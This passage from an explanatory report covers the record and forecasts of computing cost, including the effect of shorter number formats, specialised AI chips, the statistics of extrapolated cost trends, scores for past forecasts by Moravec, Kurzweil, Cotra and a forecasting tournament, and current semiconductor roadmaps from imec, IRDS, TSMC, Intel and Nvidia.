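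Del Sozzo and colleagues object that this comparison rests on only five chips and mixes number formats. Their own highest estimate, for 16-bit numbers with sparsity, is 73% a year, and the rate implied by Huang's law is nearly twice that. They also consider it implausible that number formats can keep getting shorter, which makes the law a poor basis for forecasts.

Most of the difference is easy to trace. Going from 16 bits to 4 gives a factor of four, and sparsity gives another factor of two. Without those two factors, the gain from the P100 to the B200 is about 130-fold, or 84% a year. Counting only one of the B200's two dies lowers the rate to 69% a year.

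AI companies do use the shorter formats, and a company that switches a model from 16 bits to 4 and finds the answers equally good gets more useful work from each chip. Huang's law is a fair description of past progress for users who could make every switch. The objection about forecasting still holds, because a user who has already moved to four bits can't repeat that switch.

### Training in four bits

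Running a finished model in short numbers is easier than training one, because small rounding errors can build up over many training updates. Recent experiments show four-bit training mostly works. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), a paper from Nvidia, describes a four-bit model with 12 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Its loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, stayed close to that of an 8-bit version, though a small gap appeared late in training. The four-bit model did about as well on most tests and slightly worse on coding.

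*What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several four-bit training methods on models with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens. The best method ended with a loss about 1.2% higher than 16-bit training on the smaller model and 0.8% higher on the larger one, but only with the last 15% of the network kept in 16 bits. When every layer of the smaller model was in four bits, training broke down after 300 billion tokens. The ranking of the methods did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens, so short tests could be misleading.

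Keeping some layers in 16 bits reduces the gain considerably. Suppose the last 15% of the network stays in 16 bits and does 15% of the arithmetic, and four-bit operations run four times as fast as 16-bit ones. Training then takes 0.15 + 0.85 ÷ 4 = 36% of the original time, making it 2.8 times as fast instead of four times. Compared with training entirely in 8 bits, it is only 1.4 times as fast instead of twice as fast.

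The higher loss also offsets some of the speed-up. By an early rule of thumb for language models, loss is roughly inversely proportional to the twentieth root of training computation. Making up a gap of 0.8% to 1.2% would therefore take 17% to 27% more computation, cutting the 2.8-fold speed-up to between 2.2 and 2.4. The rule is crude, but it shows why peak speed in the shortest format overstates progress for anyone training a model.

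### How much is left?

Going from four bits to one would take two more halvings. If each halving doubles speed, shorter numbers can add at most another factor of four. Reaching that would be very hard, because a one-bit number has only two possible values. The scale factors would also take up a larger share of memory. They add half a bit to each number, so the actual sizes would go from 4.5 bits to 1.5, which cuts memory use by a factor of three instead of four.

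Dally agrees that the easy steps are over, but he is more optimistic. He expects future chips to use "quite a bit less than four bits" and points out that compression can store values in less than one bit each on average. Compression would save memory and bandwidth, but a chip would presumably still have to unpack the values before multiplying them.

A logarithmic number format could save energy without making numbers shorter. The chip stores each number as an exponent with a fractional part, and multiplies two numbers by adding their exponents. Dally's four-bit example has a maximum error of 9%, compared with 13% for floating-point numbers and 33% for integers. Addition is harder because the chip has to convert the numbers first, although it can sort thousands of them into groups and convert only the totals. Dally says logarithmic numbers haven't caught on because floating-point ones are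 almost as good.

Matrix instructions can provide almost no further gains. Fetching and decoding instructions adds about 11% to the energy use of Nvidia's current chips, so eliminating that overhead would improve efficiency by about a tenth. Sparsity could add another factor of two if developers could keep only one weight in every four, instead of two, and more if chips also skipped zeros in the inputs. Manufacturers can keep adding dies, but each one costs money and uses power.

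Multiplying the remaining factors gives a rough upper limit on future gains. Shorter numbers could contribute a factor of 4, matrix instructions 1.1 and sparsity 2, or about 9 together. In 2024, Dally similarly estimated that better sparsity, number formats and data movement could make hardware another ten times as efficient. If transistors also improve threefold over twelve years, as they did before, the total is about 26, or 31% a year. Between 2012 and 2024, the same four sources contributed a factor of 2,400, or 91% a year. Even the lower rate assumes that one-bit numbers work and that transistors keep improving at their past pace. New inventions could raise it, but forecasters have no trend they can use to predict them.

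Software also produces gains that peak speeds don't measure. Dally reports that Nvidia's programmers made the H100 two and a half to three times as fast on standard AI tests within six months, without changing the chip. These gains are also limited, because a program that already achieves 40% of a chip's peak speed can become at most 2.5 times as fast.

### The accelerator wall

Other kinds of specialised chip went through the same cycle earlier. In *The Accelerator Wall* (2019), Fuchs and Wentzlaff separated the effect of better design from that of better manufacturing. They used data sheets for 1,612 CPUs and 1,001 GPUs to estimate how much faster a chip should be, given its process, size, clock speed and power. They then divided the actual gain by this estimate. The result, which they call the chip specialisation return, measures how much more designers got out of the same physical resources.

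Fuchs and Wentzlaff conclude that moving to a new type of chip gives a large gain once, and that progress then depends mainly on transistors. Their clearest case is Bitcoin mining, because every miner computes the same fixed function. The first custom mining chips were far faster for their size than the CPUs, GPUs and reprogrammable chips that miners had used before. Performance per square millimetre has since risen another 510-fold, with a factor of 307 from better transistors and 1.7 from better design. For GPUs running video games, speed rose up to 16-fold across several generations, but better design contributed a factor of at most 1.6.

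A post on the blog Computer Architecture Today explains why the returns diminish. Some tasks have one simple, obvious hardware implementation, so there is little to improve after the first good design. Others benefit from more parallel units, but these need more transistors and eventually more power than the chip can handle.

Neural networks were the exception in the study. On reprogrammable chips, their specialisation return rose as much as sixfold in about four years. Fuchs and Wentzlaff attributed this to the field being young and expected the return to level off. They also discuss Google's first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Norman Jouppi and colleagues described in 2017. Google built it because speech recognition alone could have doubled the size of its data centres. The TPU has a grid of 8-bit multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours, so it reads each number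 from memory less often. It was about 80 times as energy-efficient as a CPU. It could perform 92 trillion operations a second, 23 times as many as the K20X. Google made it with a 28-nanometre process, the same generation as the K20X, so this gain did not come from a newer process.

Nvidia's chips show a similar one-off jump. The table compares their speed in dense 16-bit arithmetic, which excludes the effects of shorter number formats and sparsity.

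| | P100 (2016) | V100 (2017) | H100 (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion operations per second | 21 | 125 | About 1,000 |
| Transistors (billions) | 15 | 21 | 80 |
| Power (watts) | 300 | 300 | 700 |
| Operations per second per transistor | 1,400 | 5,900 | 12,500 |

Tensor cores made the V100 six times as fast as the P100 at the same power, and each transistor did more than four times the work. Over the next five years, speed rose another eightfold, but the work per transistor only doubled. Nvidia achieved the rest with almost four times as many transistors.

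Fuchs and Wentzlaff explained past gains better than they forecast future ones. They assumed that transistors would stop improving at the 5-nanometre node, but manufacturers have since gone further. For neural networks on reprogrammable chips, they projected a remaining gain of only 2.1 to 3.4 times. That range doesn't apply directly to GPUs, but the eightfold rise from the V100 to the H100 suggests that such ceilings can be too low when a field is still changing.

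### Chips built for inference

Chip designers can still specialise further by designing separately for the two stages of inference, which means running a trained model. Arithmetic speed limits the first stage, when a language model processes the prompt, and memory bandwidth usually limits the second, when it generates the answer. Dally explains that every chip has a fixed ratio of arithmetic to bandwidth, so some of one or the other sits idle at each stage.

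Building a separate chip for each stage avoids some of this waste. In September 2025 Nvidia announced one for reading prompts, the Rubin CPX, which uses ordinary graphics memory instead of the more expensive stacked kind. Suppose arithmetic units and memory each make up half the cost of a chip, and the two stages take equally long. If each stage could run on a chip with only the part it needs, the hardware would cost half as much for the same amount of work. Both stages need some arithmetic units and some memory, so the actual saving would be smaller, and a company could make it only once.

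Generating answers quickly for each user is the harder problem. Dally says Blackwell systems produce around 250 tokens a second for one user and that Nvidia wants to reach 2,500 to 5,000. That requires more memory bandwidth and faster communication between chips, so the solutions have little in common with those that produced the 5,000-fold gain in arithmetic.

Specialising too far is also risky, because models change faster than chips. Dally's example is DeepSeek's V3 model, which calculates attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones) in a new way. A chip with the old method wired in would have run it badly. He therefore prefers to specialise the hardware for matrix multiplication, which almost every model needs, and leave the rest programmable.

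### Who does not benefit?

Climate models, fluid simulations and many other scientific programs need 64-bit numbers, but Del Sozzo and colleagues find that the 64-bit speed of Nvidia's top GPUs peaked with the H100 in 2022 and has fallen since. The H100 can perform about 67 trillion 64-bit operations a second, and the B300 of 2025 little more than one trillion, because Nvidia used the chip space for shorter number formats. AMD made a different choice, and its top chip of 2025 is 63 times as fast as the B300 at 64-bit arithmetic. Software can also recover part of the lost speed by building a 64-bit multiplication out of many multiplications of shorter numbers.

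Thompson and Spanuth (2019), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, predicted this kind of split. For decades nearly everyone used similar processors, so sales to one group of users paid for improvements that helped all of them. Thompson and Spanuth argue that specialised chips break this cycle by moving some users to a "fast lane" of rapidly improving hardware. The rest stay in a "slow lane" of general-purpose chips, which improve more slowly because fewer customers pay for their development.

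A task suits specialised hardware if it can run in parallel, follows a regular pattern, needs few memory accesses and tolerates imprecise numbers. It also needs enough users to pay for the design of a chip. Matrix arithmetic for AI meets most of these conditions. Programs with many unpredictable branches or only a few hundred users are poorly suited.

Specialised chips become more attractive when ordinary processors improve more slowly. Official price data, which some economists dispute, show that the performance per dollar of ordinary processors rose by 48% a year from 2000 to 2004 and has risen by less than 10% a year since 2008. If a specialised chip starts out with ten times the performance per dollar of an ordinary processor, ordinary processors improving at 48% a year catch up in about six years, perhaps before the chip has paid for its development. Catching up takes 24 years if they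 improve at 10% a year.

Thompson and Spanuth expected specialised chips to use older processes and be replaced less often, leaving less money for new factories. This part of their argument has not held so far, because AI chip companies have become some of the most important customers for advanced processes, and makers of ordinary processors can use the same factories. But these makers and their customers must compete with AI companies for supplies. The memory shortage that began in 2025 raised prices for buyers of ordinary computers, whose programs gain nothing from tensor cores.

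## How well do extrapolated trends forecast the cost of computing?

Few methods beat assuming that costs will keep falling at their past rate, but the errors grow quickly as the forecast extends further ahead. A statistically tested 95% error band for the cost of a transistor ten years ahead runs from about a tenth of the central forecast to about ten times it. Forecasts made since 2020 of the cost of an operation have so far missed by a factor of about three or four. Two of Ray Kurzweil's earlier forecasts missed by a factor of more than a hundred.

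### Tests on past data

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested six formulas on 10 to 39 years of cost data for each of 62 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, solar panels, industrial chemicals and beer. They fitted the formulas to the data up to a past date, then compared the forecasts with the actual costs after that date.

In its general form, Moore's law states that a technology's cost falls by a fixed percentage every year. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed for aircraft in 1936, states that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. Nagy and colleagues compared forecasts from these two laws with forecasts from a formula based on annual production and from others that combine or delay these variables. Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. A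 formula that combined time with cumulative production fitted past data well but forecast so badly that the researchers dropped it from the comparison.

Moore's and Wright's laws perform similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If cumulative production doubles every year and cost falls 30% a year, both laws fit the history equally well. If cumulative production then starts doubling only every two years, Wright's law predicts that cost will fall 16% a year, while Moore's law still predicts 30%. AI chips may eventually show which law forecasts better, because their sales cannot keep growing at the recent pace.

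Moore's law predicts cost from the passage of time, and Wright's law predicts it from cumulative production. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) finds that the two usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts, so agreement between them is weak confirmation of a forecast.

Nagy and colleagues found that forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between forecasting formulas. In their forecast for solar electricity, which used data up to 2009, the expected error grew from a factor of two for 2020 to about five for 2030.

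### How the error grows

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift:

*y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)*

Here *y* is the natural logarithm of the cost, *μ* is its average change per year, and *n* is a random shock with standard deviation *K*. The model is a random walk, so shocks are permanent. If a shortage raises a price by 20%, the next forecast starts from the higher price, whereas a forecaster who fits a straight line expects the price to return to the line.

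To forecast *τ* years ahead, Farmer and Lafond take the latest value of *y* and add *τ* times the estimated drift. If the estimate uses *m* yearly changes, the variance of the forecast error is

*K² × (τ + τ² ÷ m)*

The *τ* inside the brackets comes from future shocks, which accumulate year by year. The *τ² ÷ m* comes from uncertainty about the drift, since the effect of an error in the yearly rate grows with every year of the forecast. For a ten-year forecast based on 37 yearly changes, the two terms are 10 and 2.7. With only five yearly changes, they are 10 and 20, so most of the uncertainty comes from estimating the drift.

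Farmer and Lafond tested the model with 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large, because good and bad years tend to cluster. They therefore let a share *θ* of each shock carry over into the following year. A value of 0.63 matched the errors. The variance becomes

*K² × [(1 + 2θ(m − 1) ÷ m + θ²) × (τ + τ² ÷ m) − 2θ] ÷ (1 + θ²)*

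In their data, the cost of a transistor has a drift of −0.50, a fall of 39% a year, with *K* = 0.24 and 37 yearly changes. For a ten-year forecast:

- The trend predicts that the cost will fall by a factor of e⁵, or 148.
- The expression in square brackets is 2.62 × 12.7 − 1.26, or about 32. Dividing by 1.40 gives 22.9.
- The variance is 0.24² × 22.9 = 1.32, so the standard error is 1.15, a factor of 3.2 in cost.
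- A 95% band is 1.96 standard errors on either side, a factor of 9.5.

The next table gives the results for other horizons and for DRAM, whose cost fell by 36% a year, with larger shocks (*K* = 0.38).

| Series | Years ahead | Forecast fall in cost | Band with about two-thirds probability | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor | 5 | 12-fold | 6 to 26 | 3 to 53 |
| Transistor | 10 | 148-fold | 47 to 470 | 16 to 1,400 |
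| Transistor | 15 | 1,800-fold | 410 to 8,000 | 97 to 34,000 |
| DRAM | 10 | 90-fold | 15 to 560 | 2.5 to 3,200 |

These wide bands would still have been too narrow for what followed. Flamm's wafer costs imply that Intel's cost per transistor fell by 21% a year between 2002 and 2014. At that rate, it would fall elevenfold over ten years, or about thirteenfold after inflation. Both figures are just outside the 95% band, but the comparison is loose because Flamm's figures are manufacturing costs, while the transistor series may record prices. The miss is clearer for DRAM. A forecaster who still used these parameters in 2016 would have expected the price of a bit to fall by a factor of between 2 and 1,600 by 2025. In September 2025, before the worst of the shortage, the price was about the same as in 2016.

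### What the formula assumes

The error bands assume that a technology's average rate of improvement stays the same. The historical data include some changes of trend, so the tested errors allow for an average amount of such change. But a forecaster may know that a particular technology faces more than that. When supply voltages stopped falling in the mid-2000s, for example, processor clock speeds permanently lost their main source of growth. A random walk model treats the first bad years after such a change as random shocks, and it keeps forecasting the old rate until enough bad years lower the average.

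A selection effect also makes extrapolation look slightly more accurate than it would be in real forecasting. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power. Someone forecasting from the middle of the period could not have known which ones to drop. Even so, costs tended to fall more slowly than forecast at horizons beyond 11 years.

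Changing the unit of measurement causes a different problem. Moving from 16-bit to 4-bit numbers can quadruple a chip's operations per second. On the log scale, that is a jump of 1.39, almost six times the typical yearly shock for transistors. A forecaster who counts it as ordinary progress will estimate a higher drift and implicitly assume that more such moves will follow. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that consistent units are hard to find. Television sets, for example, improved greatly over the years covered by their price series.

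Forecasts for newer hardware are also less certain because its history is short. With ten yearly changes instead of 37 and the same *K*, the factor for the ten-year 95% band rises from 9.5 to about 16. The true band is wider still, because ten observations also give a poor estimate of *K*. Rapid improvement adds to the uncertainty, because technologies that improve quickly also tend to improve erratically. Across the 53 technologies, *K* is roughly 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement.

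### Scoring the published forecasts

Several well-known forecasts of computing cost are now old enough to check. The roboticist Hans Moravec published his in *Mind Children* (1988), and Kurzweil published his in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and the essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, forecast hardware prices as part of a report on when training a "transformative" AI might become affordable. She revised it in 2022.

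Two other forecasts date from 2022. Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu modelled the limits of graphics chips in *Predicting GPU Performance*, published by Epoch AI. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) collected forecasts from 169 people, including 80 "superforecasters", who had strong records in earlier contests. Hadshar (2023) converted the superforecasters' median answers into the units Cotra used in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

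Moravec and Kurzweil referred to "calculations" without specifying a number format. The table uses peak 32-bit speed to score their forecasts, except for Moravec's supercomputer forecast, for which a 64-bit measurement is available.

| Forecast | Due | Format | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988: 10¹³ operations a second for $10 million | 2010 | 64-bit | Reached in 2003 | 7 years early |
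| Moravec, 1988: the same for $1,000 | 2030 | 32-bit | Reached by 2017 on graphics cards | 13 years early |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 10¹² a second for $1,000 | 2009 | 32-bit | Reached in 2008 on graphics cards | 1 year early |
| Kurzweil, 1999: 2 × 10¹⁶ a second for $4,000 in 1999 dollars | 2019 | 32-bit | 1.5 × 10¹⁴ | 130 times too high |
| Kurzweil, 2001: 2 × 10¹⁶ a second for $1,000 | 2023 | 32-bit | 9 × 10¹³ | 220 times too high |
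| Cotra, 2020: 4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar | 2025 | 16-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 2.7 times too low |
| Cotra, 2022: 3.8 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar | 2025 | 16-bit | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 3.5 times too high |
| Tournament, 2022: 7 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar | 2024 | 32-bit | About 3 × 10¹⁸, chip only | About 4 times too low |
| Tournament, 2022: price halves every 4.1 years | 2050 | – | – | Not yet due |
| Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022: a chip's speed stops rising at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ a second | 2027–35 | 32-bit | 1.05 × 10¹⁴ in 2025 | Not yet due |

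### Moravec and Kurzweil

Moravec's two dates imply a ten-thousandfold improvement in 20 years, or tenfold every five years. Nordhaus later measured the same pace for 1945 to 2006. Virginia Tech passed the supercomputer target in 2003 with a $5.2 million cluster of 1,100 Apple desktop computers. In 2017 Nvidia sold a $699 graphics card with a peak of 11 trillion 32-bit operations a second.

The second success depends on counting graphics cards. Moravec was thinking of general-purpose machines, and a desktop processor that AMD launched in 2024 for about $650 peaks at only 5 trillion operations per second. If he meant ordinary processors, his forecast for 2030 is still open.

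Kurzweil's forecast for 2009 also holds only if graphics cards count, because that year's desktop processors reached only about a tenth of the target. His later forecasts fail even with graphics cards. His forecasts for 2009 and 2019 imply that performance per dollar would rise 5,000-fold in ten years, or 134% a year. By AI Impacts' measure, the 32-bit price-performance of graphics chips grew about 19% a year between 2011 and 2019.

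Kurzweil expected the rate of progress to increase, and data from the preceding years appeared to support him. He was writing near the end of the fastest period in the history of computing. In 1999, Jim Gray also wrote in *What Next?* that progress seemed to be accelerating. Moravec's steady long-run average proved more accurate than a curve fitted to that fast period.

Kurzweil's forecast for 2023 is too high by a factor of 220 when measured in 32-bit operations. Nvidia's top consumer card of that year performs about 32 times as many sparse 4-bit operations, and counting those instead reduces the error to a factor of seven. At the rate Del Sozzo and colleagues measured for 32-bit operations per dollar, a 32-fold improvement would take more than twelve years.

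### Cotra's hardware prices

Cotra assumed that operations per dollar would double every 2.5 years, or grow 32% a year, and level off after a millionfold gain by 2100. She called these numbers the least robust in her report. Hadshar quotes her as saying she had neither read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed a hardware expert. Yet the growth rate has held up well. Del Sozzo and colleagues measured growth of 41% a year for 16-bit operations on Nvidia's datacenter chips from 2007 to 2025, and V100 and B200 prices from Zheng and colleagues imply 27% a year from 2017 to 2024.

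Her starting point needed more correction. In 2022 she raised it for three reasons: Nvidia's newest chip was two to three times better value than the one she had used, large companies paid only a third to a half of the listed rental price, and programs were running at about half of peak speed instead of a third. Together these changes raised her forecast for 2025 more than ninefold, equal to about eight years of progress at 32% annual growth.

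Whether the revision improved the forecast depends on which costs are counted. The table uses the full cost of a B200, including its server, building and electricity, and assumes it runs at 40% of peak speed. By that measure, the 2020 forecast of operations per dollar was too low, and the 2022 forecast was too high by a slightly larger factor. If only the chip's price is counted and the chip always runs at peak speed, a dollar bought 7 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is more than even the revised forecast. Hadshar also concluded in 2023 that the revised forecast was too low, using an estimate from Epoch AI. But the full cost is the fairer test, because Cotra wanted to know what a company would pay for a training run.

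*Transformative AI and Compute* lists the sources of gain behind Cotra's forecast for the next 20 years. Better transistors contribute a factor of 3, and chips designed for deep learning contribute a factor of 6. A maturing industry contributes three factors of 2 by spreading its research costs over longer periods, accepting lower prices and producing at larger scale. Together these multiply to 144, or 28% a year. Specialised design has delivered its share quickly, since chips have already moved to 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. The savings from maturity have not appeared yet, as Nvidia still replaces its designs rapidly and earns high margins. This part of the forecast runs to about 2040.

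### The tournament

Forecasters in the tournament predicted the lowest price of a billion operations a second on a widely used processor at the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Hadshar converted the 2024 forecasts into operations per dollar, with a median of 7 × 10¹⁷ and a 90% range of 3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸. In January 2024, Nvidia launched a $599 card with a peak of 35.5 trillion 32-bit operations a second. Running at 40% of peak for four years, it would perform about 3 × 10¹⁸ operations per dollar. The size of the error depends on the assumed service life, but Hadshar also found that the 2023 value was already above the top of the range.

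The forecasters were predicting only two years ahead, so the pace of progress cannot explain much of the error. Many of them started from the wrong price. One team reported that five of its eight members had relied on an outdated Wikipedia table, and several had predicted prices for 2024 that were higher than those already available.

Specialists have also misjudged this baseline. AI Impacts recorded a lowest price of about $3 per billion operations a second in April 2015, but its later data put the price below $1 from 2008 onward. Its *Current FLOPS prices* (2015, later updated) estimates that the price in November 2017 was between 3 cents and $3.

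Even a question about a date only months away can be impossible to settle. In *What will be the lowest tabulated cost of a teraflop of computing…*, Anthony (2018) asked users of the forecasting website Metaculus for the lowest listed price of a trillion operations a second that year. Their median answer was $26.50, but the site resolved the question as "Ambiguous". On another Metaculus question, the median forecast for when that speed will cost less than $1 is May 2030. Nvidia's consumer cards of 2025 still cost about $17 to $20 for that speed in 32-bit arithmetic, though one of them cost about 56 cents for it in sparse 4-bit arithmetic.

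The superforecasters' longer-term answers imply that prices will halve every 4.1 years between 2024 and 2050. Recent trends have been both faster and slower than that. The 16-bit price-performance of datacenter chips doubles about every two years. The price of 32-bit operations on consumer cards fell from 3 cents in 2017, AI Impacts' lowest estimate, to about 1.7 cents in 2024, which implies a halving time of about eight years. The question did not specify which measure to forecast.

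### Models with physical limits

Hobbhahn and Besiroglu tried to account for the limit on transistor size in their forecast. In data on 1,948 graphics chips released between 2006 and 2021, they found that transistor size and the number of cores explained almost all the progress in the speed of 32-bit calculations. They then assumed that transistors could not become much smaller than a silicon atom. In their model, progress stops between 2027 and 2035, when a chip can perform between 10¹⁴ and 10¹⁵ operations a second.

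Nvidia's top consumer chip passed the lower limit in January 2025, with a peak of 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second. Its 2022 predecessor reached 83 trillion, so speed rose by only 27% in a little over two years, which is consistent with a slowdown. The upper limit is still almost ten times as high. The model's main weakness is that it takes transistor size from process names such as "7nm", which no longer describe a real dimension. It also leaves out tensor cores and shorter number formats, the main sources of progress for AI, so even a correct forecast of when 32-bit speed stops rising would be little help in predicting the cost of training an AI model.

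Epoch AI was less definite in another 2022 projection, which weighted three scenarios in which computation becomes ten times cheaper in 12 years (75%), 7 years (20%) or 4 years (5%). Del Sozzo and colleagues' rate for 16-bit operations is close to the 7-year scenario. The scenarios cover at least another decade, so the slowest could still prove right.

### Extrapolation or engineering?

Engineers' forecasts have done better than extrapolation when progress depended on something that was running out and had no substitute. In 1975 Moore saw that designers had little wasted space left on their chips, and he correctly expected the doubling time to lengthen. Both methods failed to forecast clock speed, but the engineers came closer. The 1990s trend, extended from 2004 to 2014, overshoots Intel's actual speed about thirtyfold, while the roadmap's long-run rate overshoots it between four- and fivefold.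 The roadmap committee had allowed for the limit on pipelining but not for the limit on voltage.

Extrapolation has done better when designers could replace one source of gain with another. Nvidia's GPUs, for example, soon improved by more than the ceiling that Fuchs and Wentzlaff had projected for a different kind of neural-network chip. An engineering forecast adds up the improvements that experts already know about, so it tends to omit the ones nobody has thought of yet. An extrapolated trend includes them, on the assumption that people will keep finding them as often as before.

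Simple trends also compare well with individual judgement in forecasting more broadly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reviews 38 resolved questions from the tournament. Neither superforecasters nor experts beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, and their combined median did not clearly beat it either. The institute notes that many of the questions involved slowly changing quantities, which makes extending a trend look more accurate. The superforecasters were far too cautious about AI, giving it only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025.

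Experts may also have a stake in what they forecast. Farmer and Lafond cite decades of forecasts that put the cost of US nuclear power at about a third of its actual level. But extrapolating trends can also mislead. Farmer and Lafond calculated that, on past trends, solar could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, whereas a scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels supplying 16% of electricity in 2050. Solar supplied about 7% of electricity in 2024, so the extrapolation was far too fast, though the agency's scenario now looks much too slow.

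Engineering forecasts are weakest when they depend on a particular invention. Much of the long-run difference between Cotra's forecast and that of the tournament's superforecasters came from how likely they thought something like optical computing was to cut prices. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* finds that MIT's *Technology Review* did poorly at picking breakthrough technologies, and suggests watching for technologies that are already improving quickly. Optical and quantum computers may yet meet that criterion, but neither has a record of falling prices for general arithmetic that a forecaster could extrapolate.

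### The many ends of Moore's law

People have predicted the end of Moore's law for about as long as it has had a name. Zhang (2022), in *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, repeats an old joke that the number of people who believe it is dead doubles every two years. Forecasters usually identified a real problem but were wrong to expect it to stop progress.

In 1972 Bruce Hoeneisen and Carver Mead calculated that a working transistor could not have a channel much shorter than 0.25 micrometres. Manufacturers went below that length in the late 1990s by changing the transistor's voltages and internal structure. In 1999 Paul Packan of Intel warned in the journal *Science* that the insulating layer under the gate was becoming too thin and that no solution was known. The layer did stop getting thinner a few years later. Intel changed the layer's material in 2007 and kept shrinking the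 rest of the transistor.

Intel researchers concluded in 2003 that shrinking would end one or two generations after a 16-nanometre process, which they expected around 2018. Chipmakers were selling processes with that label by 2015 and have since introduced five more generations, down to "2nm". But the physical limit they identified was a gate about 5 nanometres long, and gates are still more than twice that length. Density kept rising because designers found other ways to pack transistors together.

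The prediction that has held up best came from Robert Colwell, a former Intel chief architect then at the US defence research agency DARPA, who said in 2013 that economics would end Moore's law before physics did. He picked 2020 as the earliest date, or perhaps 2022, at the 7- or 5-nanometre generation. Static memory cells stopped shrinking around then, and Bajarin estimates that the cost of a transistor is no longer falling. Transistor counts kept rising after Colwell's date, but mostly because manufacturers joined several dies in one package.

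"The end" can therefore mean a halt in shrinking, a longer doubling time or a cost that stops falling, and these happen at different times. Zhang offers a formula for a gradual slowdown instead of a halt. In it, the logarithm of transistor density grows in proportion to

*x ÷ ln x*

where *x* is the number of years since 1943. He bets that the formula will hold for another twenty years. The slowdown it describes is very mild. If density doubled every two years in 1975, the formula gives a doubling time of 2.3 years in 2026 and 2.4 in 2046. Zhang himself puts the recent doubling time at more than three years, so even a curve designed to capture the slowdown understates it.

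## What does the record imply for the cost of an operation in the next ten to fifteen years?

An operation will probably cost about a tenth as much in 2036 as in 2026. The fall could be as small as 2.6-fold if only transistors improve, or as large as 54-fold if the fastest recent trend continues. Physical limits allow any of these outcomes. Of the main current roadmaps and company plans, only the IRDS sets a target for cost.

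### The roadmaps in force

imec updated its roadmap for processors in May 2026. *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) explains its targets, which run from today's "2nm" generation, N2, to A2 in about 2041. (The A stands for ångström, a tenth of a nanometre.) Two of them determine how many circuits fit on a chip. The gate pitch is the distance from one transistor gate to the next, and the cell height is the height of the standard blocks from which designers build logic. TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026) gives dates for most of the nodes.

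| Node | Year | Gate pitch (nm) | Cell height (nm) | Cells per unit area (N2 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 | 132 | 1.0 |
| A14 | 2028 | 45 | 115 | 1.2 |
| A5 | 2035–36 | 42 | 64 | 2.4 |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 | 50 | 3.2 |

Density therefore rises by about 10% a year, or 3.2-fold in twelve years, compared with 64-fold if it doubled every two years. Most of the gain comes from shorter cells, because the gate pitch stays at 42 nanometres from about 2030 until the mid-2030s. A 2017 IRDS white paper had projected that the pitch would shrink to 24 nanometres before levelling off after 2024, according to Design And Reuse's *Roadmap Says CMOS Ends ~2024*.

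To make the cells shorter, imec wants to stack the two kinds of transistor in a logic circuit. In *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies*, imec expects manufacturers to start stacking at A7, the "0.7 nm" node, but also describes ways to reach A7 without it. In imec's latest experiments, 85% of the lower transistors worked, up from 45%. A processor needs almost all of its billions of transistors to work. TSMC has demonstrated a stacked test circuit with about 1,000 transistors. A chart described by Wccftech puts A7 in 2034 and A3 in 2040, two years later than the date TrendForce reports.

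The IRDS's cost target has become much less ambitious. IRDS's *More Moore* (2016) set a target of cutting the cost of a die by 30% to 35% with each new node, every two to three years. IRDS's *More Moore* (2020) sets a target of only 15%, which means that a dollar buys 6% to 8% more each year. Even that is hard to reconcile with the other 2020 targets, which allow a wafer to cost up to 30% more and require die area to shrink by at least 30%. At exactly those values, a die costs 1.3 × 0.7 = 91% as much as before, a saving of 9% rather than 15%.

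The 2020 edition also sets a target of at least 30% less energy per switching event at each node, but projects an average reduction of 11%. The latest IRDS release is the 2025 update. The IRDS (2024) edition still lists cost alongside power, performance and area. In *Advanced Logic Transistor Innovation Towards "Beyond 2nm" Technology*, Hiramoto and Wakabayashi use that edition's projections to show that gains in speed and energy have slowed while power density keeps rising.

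The companies' own plans cover shorter periods. TSMC expects volume production of its A14 process in late 2028, according to Shilov. It promises up to 15% more speed or 30% less power than its 2nm process, and over 20% more logic density. That is about 6% more density a year if the two processes arrive three years apart. Intel aims to put a trillion transistors in one package by 2030. In March 2025 Nvidia announced the chips Rubin for 2026, Rubin Ultra for 2027 and Feynman for 2028. It gave Rubin a peak of 50,000 trillion four-bit operations a second and Rubin Ultra twice that, but with four processor dies instead of two.

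| Plan | Runs to | Main quantities | Cost target |
|---|---|---|---|
| imec, 2026 | 2041 | Gate pitch, cell height, wire spacing, memory density and bandwidth | None |
| IRDS, 2020 | 2034 | Speed, energy, area and cost at each node | 15% less per die at each node |
| TSMC, A14 | 2028 | Speed, power and density | None |
| Intel | 2030 | Transistors per package | None |
| Nvidia | 2028 | Release dates and peak speed | None |

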